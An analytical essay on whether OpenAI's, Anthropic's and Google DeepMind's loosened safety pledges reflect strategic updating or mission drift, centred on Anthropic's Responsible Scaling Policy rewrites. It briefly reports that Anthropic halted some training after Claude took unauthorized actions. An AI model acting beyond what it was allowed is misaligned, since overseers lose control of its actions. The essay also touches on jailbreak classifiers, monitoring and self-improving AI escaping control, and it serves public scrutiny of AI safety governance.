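# Telling strategic updating from mission drift at AI labs

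## The question, the companies and their pledges

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. All three say they want the technology to be safe and beneficial, and OpenAI and Anthropic were founded largely for that reason. Between them, the companies have since entered an open race to build the strongest systems, disclosed less of their research, and loosened written safety pledges. They usually attribute these changes to what they have learned about the technology and their rivals, while critics attribute them to financial motives.

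Anthropic's conduct in 2026 seems to support both accounts. On 24 February the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks from its models, and dropped its pledge to pause developing and releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. In November it nevertheless delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, put the delay at six weeks or more and said that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. On 1 September,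 Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had described an earlier halt in some training environments while the company added monitoring.

The two events of 2026 fit a sincere company and a compromised one about equally well. Anthropic may have given up a promise it no longer believed in and kept the practice, or it may have freed itself from an obligation that was about to become burdensome and then paused at a time and for a length of its own choosing. An outsider needs some other way to tell which happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was less interested in the motive. Adler told Fortune (2026) that the earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions.

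### The companies and their money

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its donors, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money, because it now expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

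Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in OpenAI and had raised the total above $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. Investors supplied a further $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit business with no cap on returns. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and held 26% of its shares when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In June 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company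 advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed papers for a possible public offering.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the founding idea was that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it. On this view, a careful company can reduce the risk from its own models and also induce other companies to copy its practices, since recruits and customers will favour the careful firm. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that the careful company has more influence on rivals when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Anthropic is funded by investors and by sales of its model, Claude. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve certain of the company's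 decisions about risk.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then apply it to other problems. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The lab has no separate shareholders to satisfy, since it is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and draws on Google's revenue. It faces commercial pressure because its owner needs to keep up in search, cloud computing and consumer products. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, Hassabis, who still runs the lab, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. Semafor reports that both Hassabis and Amodei have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

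### What the companies promised

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these documents.

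The basic pledge is a conditional promise, which Anthropic (2026), in the post announcing its new policy, describes as an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company must bring in stricter safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with no more than, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Once a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic undertakes to maintain classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also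 needs them during development.

Few thresholds can be measured directly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for instance, is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Five weeks after adopting this wording, the company had to clarify it because readers could not tell whether it referred to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. The company's log of policy versions records the change (Anthropic, 2026). Whoever decides whether a model has crossed such a threshold has a good deal of discretion, and so far the company itself has made that decision.

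The early RSP earned its reputation for strictness from its pause commitment, but Williams and Freund point to an escape clause, a provision that lets a company set a pledge aside under stated conditions. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. From the second version on, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 made pausing optional in most circumstances by removing the general commitment, though it kept two narrower ones. While Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. In April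 2026, the company added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish. OpenAI later wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, that it still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

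The main changes come in three kinds: building at the frontier and raising the money for it, publishing less, and loosening pledges.

| Date | Company | Kind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Publishing | Announces that it expects to publish less of its research |
| March 2019 | OpenAI | Building | Creates a capped-profit company to raise billions for computing |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Publishing | Releases GPT-4 without disclosing its size, architecture or training data |
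| March 2023 | Anthropic | Building | Puts its first model, Claude, on the market |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Pledges | Widens the RSP's escape clause, as Williams and Freund record |
| February 2025 | Google | Pledges | Removes from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Pledges | Reserves a right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
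| May 2025 | Anthropic | Pledges | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its current security standard must cover |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Building | Becomes a public benefit corporation and issues ordinary shares with no cap on returns |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pledges | Drops the general pause commitment |

The companies also tightened some rules over the same years, so a list of the rules they loosened cannot by itself show their overall direction. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of its Risk Reports, the company's periodic published assessments of the overall risk from its models. Still, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, a critical source, concluded after the February rewrite that none of the three companies had a robust commitment against releasing AI that it judged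 highly dangerous.

### Mission, strategy and pledge

Arguments about these changes often go wrong because some people are talking about a lab's mission and others about its strategy or its pledges. A mission is the purpose an organisation exists to serve, and a strategy is its current plan for serving that purpose. A pledge is a promise to act, or not to act, in a specified way.

OpenAI's Charter contains a mission, a strategy and a pledge. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Part of the strategy is the claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. The pledge is that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes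 close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

An organisation may revise its strategy whenever its beliefs change, and it would serve its mission badly if it refused. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might alter its structure "as the world changes" while its commitment to the mission stayed fixed. But a pledge is valuable because other people can rely on it even when the company has strategic reasons to break it. So a company can have a sound strategic reason for breaking a pledge and still owe an explanation to the people who relied on it. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0, but they also report a loss of trust among people who had understood the pause commitment as binding, and they fault Anthropic for never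 correcting that impression.

Mission statements are of limited use for detecting change, since almost any strategy is compatible with benefiting humanity. Their wording does sometimes change, but an edit may reflect new aims or only new drafting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission in its annual tax filing. Euronews (2026) compared the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 with its Charter and found more emphasis on society's part in adapting to each new level of AI capability. The goals that matter here are those an organisation serves in practice, which can be seen in what it funds, postpones and refuses to sell.

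### Updating, drift and rationalization

Strategic updating means changing how a lab pursues a fixed mission because evidence about the world has changed. Anthropic's February 2026 change would count as updating if the company still wanted what it had wanted in 2023, but had learned that rivals and governments would not follow its example as far as it had hoped, and had concluded that stopping on its own would do more harm than good.

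Mission drift is a gradual shift in the goals an organisation serves in practice, whether or not its members notice. If Anthropic drifted, it began keeping up with competitors as a way to influence them and slowly came to protect its position for its own sake. This could have happened without anyone deciding it, as staff who were uncomfortable with the pace left, new recruits took it for granted, and each quarter's plans started from the previous quarter's revenue.

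Rationalization means finding acceptable reasons for a choice that something else drove. People often do it sincerely. An executive may fully believe an argument about competitors, yet would have examined it much harder if accepting it had meant losing sales. Rationalization can therefore accompany mission drift and help to hide it. But an argument adopted for convenience can still be right, so an outsider who exposes the motive still has to address the argument itself.

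A sharper test than the definitions for telling updating from drift is whether the company would have made the change on the same evidence if it had brought no commercial gain. If so, the change counts as updating; if not, the gain was necessary to the decision, and the change counts as drift.

The question is hard to apply because nobody can observe the alternative history. Companies that believe their influence depends on being at the frontier will also say that commercial success helps them serve the mission. Anthropic argues that a developer which falls behind loses its ability to do safety research, and revenue pays for that research. If we imagine away all the commercial gain, we also remove some of the mission's own reasons for the decision. In a fairer version of the test, we would keep the company's technical position the same and assume only that its owners and staff would earn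 the same amount whatever they decided. Even then, the evidence may be biased, because a company chooses which questions to investigate and may look hardest for findings that would permit what it already wants to do.

### Why the profitable cases are hard to read

The motive for a change is harder to establish than whether relevant evidence had changed beforehand or whether the change was profitable. Combining the answers to those two questions gives four possible cases.

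| | The change brought commercial gain | The change brought no gain, or a loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant evidence had changed** | Updating and drift would both produce it | Updating is the natural explanation |
| **Relevant evidence had not changed** | Drift is the natural explanation | Neither explains it; error, internal politics or outside pressure might |

Most of the changes in the chronology belong in the upper left cell. By 2019 OpenAI had new evidence that the most impressive systems were those that used the most computing power, and its new structure also gave it access to investors. More capable models are more dangerous in the wrong hands, but withholding their details also keeps those details from competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to a rival. More companies were building powerful models than when it wrote its first framework,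 but the clause would also keep it from losing customers to a less careful company. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, saw only the competitive motive. In a LinkedIn message that Fortune (2025) quoted, he took the clause as a signal that nothing OpenAI says about AI safety is "carved in stone". OpenAI had attached conditions, including that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

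The February 2026 rewrite fits the same pattern. Anthropic cited slow government action, tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and security standards that no company can reach alone. Each reason rested at least partly on something learned since 2023. The rewrite also reduced the chance that Anthropic would have to halt its main product line while others kept selling.

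As models become more capable, their developers learn new things about the risks. The same progress brings in more revenue, attracts more rivals and gives developers more to lose by not advancing. New evidence about risk and stronger commercial incentives therefore tend to appear at the same time, so the timing is only weak evidence of bad faith.

Fewer cases fall outside that cell. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. The halt in some training environments in the summer of 2026 followed unauthorised actions by Claude, so there was new evidence, and the immediate effect was a cost. The November delay also belongs in the right-hand column if it was as costly as Amodei maintains. No particular incident prompted that delay, so its row depends on whether a general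 rise in what models can do counts as new evidence. Clean examples of the lower left cell are scarce, partly because a company can nearly always name something in the world that has changed.

### Weighing an observation

In the crowded cell, an outsider has to work with probabilities, using the likelihood ratio. This is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another.

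Suppose someone starts with even odds between updating and drift. A company then loosens a pledge and publishes no account of what evidence would have led it to keep the pledge. Suppose that a company which is really updating would leave this out with probability 0.3, since honest organisations also explain themselves badly, and that a drifting company would do so with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 in favour of drift. Bayes' rule then gives

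P(drift | omission) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3.

The observation has raised the probability of drift from one half to two thirds, which is a real shift but far from proof. The figures are only illustrative, but some consequences of the arithmetic do not depend on them. A more trusting observer, who began with a probability of one quarter, would end at 40% after the same omission. Two people can therefore agree on how to read a piece of evidence and still disagree about the company, because they started from different probabilities. An observation that is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. Companies' assurances that their mission has not changed are close to this, since a company that had drifted without noticing would give the same assurance.

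Several observations can strengthen the evidence if they are independent. A second one with a ratio of 2 would raise the odds to four to one, or 80%. But ten newspaper reports of the same policy change count as one observation, and so do several revisions that follow from a single decision.

Updating and drift can both partly explain the same change, though the calculation treats them as competing explanations. New evidence may explain why a company had to drop a pledge, while commercial pressure may explain how much of it the company dropped, or how soon. Version 3.0 of the RSP may be such a case. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that found the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible", and a company has good reason not to promise on its own what nobody can yet do. That finding has no bearing on easier commitments that Anthropic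 could have added but did not. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. It is therefore better to ask the counterfactual question about each provision separately than about the policy as a whole, because the answers may differ.

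## The case that the changes reflect learning

The best-documented case for strategic updating is version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, because the company and the person who led the rewrite both explained at length what they thought was wrong with the old policy. Williams and Freund credit Holden Karnofsky with leading the rewrite. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He thinks Anthropic learned from running the old policy that some promises push a company to build better safeguards, while others mainly give it reasons to misjudge its own models.

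### How the old policy worked

Anthropic grouped the safeguards its capability thresholds called for into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 safeguards, for instance, guarded against misuse for chemical or biological weapons and theft of a model's weights. The company specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about the models that would need them.

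Anthropic expected the policy to influence its own staff first, by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. It expected other companies to adopt similar policies, which governments could then turn into law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use its test results to persuade rivals and governments to act too. The higher levels depended on this because the company doubted that it could protect a model against state-backed attackers by itself. It hoped that governments would recognise the danger and help by the time models were that capable.

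Parts of this plan worked. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. Karnofsky reports that researchers prioritised this work largely because of the RSP. The policy also helped with coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners offering Claude on their own platforms had to run the same screening. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky believes the defences would be weaker without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether they deserved so much of the company's effort.

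The results for security were more mixed. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make a large model slow to steal. They also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Karnofsky concluded that a policy drives useful work when its targets are ambitious but achievable, which proved true of the jailbreak target but not of the requirements for the later levels. This is an insider's judgement about cause and effect, but outsiders can at least see that the safeguards exist and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

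### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is widest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover misuse by the developer's employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse central logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the main findings.

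| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | General commitment, subject to an escape clause | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | One for doing an entry-level researcher's job, another for dramatically faster progress | Only the threshold for dramatically faster progress |
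| Plans for later safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Published assessments | Reports on particular capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on all public models and some internal ones |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No general duty to match them | "Significant effort" to match them if the cost is similar |

The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces distant requirements with public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to attack its own classifiers and compared the results with those of bounties it ran between April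 and September. Anthropic can still lower a goal, but it has committed to trying not to do so simply because it failed to reach it.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. It may argue that its models add little danger because rivals' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

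The new threshold for automated research is the hardest change to explain as learning. Under the old policy, a model crossed the lower threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company would then have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them. Version 3.0 has no such threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the line, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic may have dropped the threshold because the test no longer gave clear answers, or because it was about to face the requirement. Its conduct slightly favours the first explanation. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every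 new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one on Opus 4.6 that same month.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks the policy covers. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new text. They suggest the company may now think these risks are unlikely to become catastrophic. That would be a kind of learning, but the evidence for it is poor because the company did not state this reason.

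### Unclear tests and costly answers

The old thresholds did not clearly show when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that a model posed little risk. But good scores did not show that the risk was high, since knowing biology is different from helping an amateur succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More than nine months after the company adopted ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, Karnofsky wrote that it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

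The ambiguity mainly hurt Anthropic's efforts to persuade others. The company protected its own models without being sure they were dangerous, but it could hardly ask governments and rivals to take expensive action over a danger it could not demonstrate. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince everyone else.

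This explains why Anthropic changed how it assesses risk, but not why it dropped the pause, since a cautious developer that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could wait until it can tell. Anthropic did act cautiously under uncertainty in 2025, when the safeguards were affordable, so the case for dropping the general pledge depends on what the next safeguards would have cost.

Karnofsky expected Anthropic's security commitment to be too burdensome to keep. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds at which its safeguards had to withstand state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such safeguards in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be much the same. RAND's finding that the highest standard, Security Level 5, is not currently possible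 supports part of this argument. Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable attackers, but Williams and Freund identify the commitment that Anthropic turned into a recommendation as Level 4. RAND's finding does not show that Level 4 is unachievable.

The old policy also made it harder for staff to assess models candidly, because finding that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds could have stopped the company's work. Karnofsky feared that staff would constantly have to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

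The evidence for the incentive comes mostly from insiders who wanted the change. They also admit that commercial consequences could bias the company's own risk assessments, which is close to saying that the old policy encouraged rationalization. Version 3.0 addresses this bias by reducing the consequences of an unwelcome finding. Assessors can then report a danger more freely, but the company also has more freedom to continue despite it.

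### The argument against pausing alone

The old plan relied on governments to act in time. Karnofsky recalls that the first RSP appeared near a high point of political interest in AI risk, shortly before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order on AI. Anthropic counts the state and European laws that drew on the RSP among the policy's successes, but it found that the US federal government had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth over safety. Karnofsky adds that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. He undersells the European Union's code of practice, whose signatories agree to proceed only if a model's systemic risks are acceptable, although the companies judge this themselves.

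Anthropic argues that, without binding rules for everyone, a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. He also does not think governments would have listened, because a company raising the alarm in the political climate of early 2026 would have looked deluded. In his view, the leader in a race is often best placed to propose that everyone slow down.

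These are predictions, and in version 3.0 Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The argument is also stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company with a lead of several months could stop for a few weeks without letting anyone else set the pace. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted the collective action the company says it needs, a possible benefit that Karnofsky discounts.

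Karnofsky thinks that a company could be right to pause alone in some future circumstances, but that he cannot describe them well enough in advance to justify a binding promise. His disagreement with critics is therefore largely about whether the greater risk is that a fixed rule forces the company to stop at the wrong time, or that leaders with discretion never decide the time is right.

### First attempts and promises nobody would keep

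Karnofsky also argues more generally that people who design something new should expect to get important parts of it wrong, and nobody had run a policy of this kind before 2023. The policy's first year supports this. Anthropic had promised a full round of tests every three months, and found that its teams were hurrying to repeat the tests instead of improving them. It had also promised to test with a wide margin, so that it would have warning well before further scaling took a model over a threshold, but found that it could not predict the effects of scaling confidently enough to say how wide the margin was. It revised both rules in October 2024.

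Those changes corrected details, whereas version 3.0 changed the central promise. Karnofsky says he would have expected changes this large from the start, because he has seen other new projects become almost unrecognisable. Many people who thought the pause commitment was the point of the policy did not expect them, and a company is not entitled to break a promise just because a new policy is likely to contain mistakes. The case for learning also requires the principle that leaving in place a pledge nobody would keep misleads people more than removing it does.

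Legislators may see less need for binding rules if they think companies will stop voluntarily, and employees may choose where to work on the same assumption. Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly by itself. If he is right, dropping the pledge showed governments that they cannot leave the decision to the companies.

Williams and Freund reach the same conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could have honoured the pledge and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the pledge, explain why, and introduce other measures.

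The weak point in this reasoning is that a pledge can itself make a pause more likely, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic had a 15% chance of making a necessary pause under the pledge and a 5% chance without it. The pledge would still have misled anyone who relied on it, but removing it would have cut the chance of a necessary pause by two thirds. Version 3.0 is better on balance only if the gain in candour, together with the new reports and goals, outweighs that loss.

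### Why two outside analysts became more positive

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the changes at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They grew more positive on closer study, since they had already doubted that the company would ever pause and the old commitment had always been conditional. GovAI, the research organisation that published their analysis, notes that its blog posts represent their authors' own views.

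They also credited Anthropic for what it added. Risk Reports cover some internal models, which can be dangerous before any release, and explain the company's decisions to proceed. Williams and Freund's March 2026 update found that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. It was also easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans were realistic from the Roadmap than from the undefined ASL-4 standards. Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, but this is only weak evidence of its motives because it had already paid to build them.

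Williams and Freund describe a less visible change in the baseline for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from demanding requirements and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker requirements and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements might produce similar results if Anthropic had perfect information about its competitors. But Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know what its rivals are doing, and the starting point then decides the outcome.

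They still had several objections after changing their minds. Other companies might copy the loosening without copying the reports and goals. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. And if no company can solve the problem alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since partly answered that last objection. In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on how quickly AI may be used to improve itself.

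Williams and Freund asked whether the new policy was an improvement, not why Anthropic adopted it. Their support makes it more plausible that a company with an unchanged mission would have written version 3.0, but a company that had drifted could have adopted the same text for worse reasons.

### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In May, it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it gave well-resourced teams significant help. Now a model reaches it if such a team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. The new threshold is more precise, but probably also harder to meet.

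In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) introduced the third wording of the threshold for automated research in less than five months. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

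In Anthropic's example of what "twice" means, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if that gain comes in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

Version 3.4 also excludes a case that many readers might have counted. If AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same, the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that this steady pace would probably continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. The company concedes that this has been hard to put into words. The repeated redrafting supports its claim that nobody knew how to write such thresholds in 2023, but it also shows how much freedom the company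 has to decide what counts as crossing one.

Under other changes made in July, Anthropic must disclose, at least in general terms, when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. It now has to show the full text to only 200 or more employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on these changes and on its coverage of unreleased models.

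The first real test of Karnofsky's argument about incentives came in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic disclosed that it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In a technical report a day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

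Under the old policy, a comparable finding would have required protection against state-backed attackers, a level of security that Anthropic considered unachievable. The company announced the finding under the new policy before any released model had clearly met the threshold, much as Karnofsky's argument would predict. But this is modest evidence for his argument. A company has legal reasons to disclose important risks to prospective shareholders, and a company that had drifted from its mission would also find the announcement easier to make once it no longer triggered a general duty to pause.

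Less than three weeks later, Anthropic delayed training anyway and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In the essay announcing this, Amodei still called a halt to all AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic's theory of change was the same, but that everything was now happening faster.

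## The case that the changes reflect commercial pressure

Amodei maintains that Anthropic's theory of change has not changed. His critics see this as part of the problem, because if a careful company has to stay at the frontier to do any good, its leaders can justify almost any step that keeps it there, and the same steps bring in revenue. Many critics accept that Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), on the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

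Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, is harsher. She thinks Anthropic's efforts to prevent harm always fell short, and that in February 2026 it merely dropped a "veneer of safety". If she is right, "drift" is too generous, because it implies that Anthropic once had a safety mission.

### Warning about a race while running in it

CAIS organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to court investors,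 employees and the public, has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as the founder of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These people probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Their signatures show how widely people distrust the company, but they are weak evidence of why it changed its policies.

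Constantin reports that CAIS based the accusation on claims that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The pitch to investors is weak evidence of drift, because a company that sincerely thought automated research was close and dangerous would also have to tell shareholders about it. The word "quietly" also poorly describes the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and defended at length, though the word fits some earlier edits better.

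The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it stronger in some ways than a rival proposal and weaker in others. He concluded in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would eventually like to see. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

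Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed actions that seemed at odds with Anthropic's warnings. Replying in October, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He also said that, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular, the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, than the one that passed. More broadly, he argued that many of the criticised actions follow from the "race to the top".

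Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), observes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the heads of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building such machines anyway by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares does not claim to know whether this is moral, but he insists that anyone who takes on such a responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly leave them no choice.

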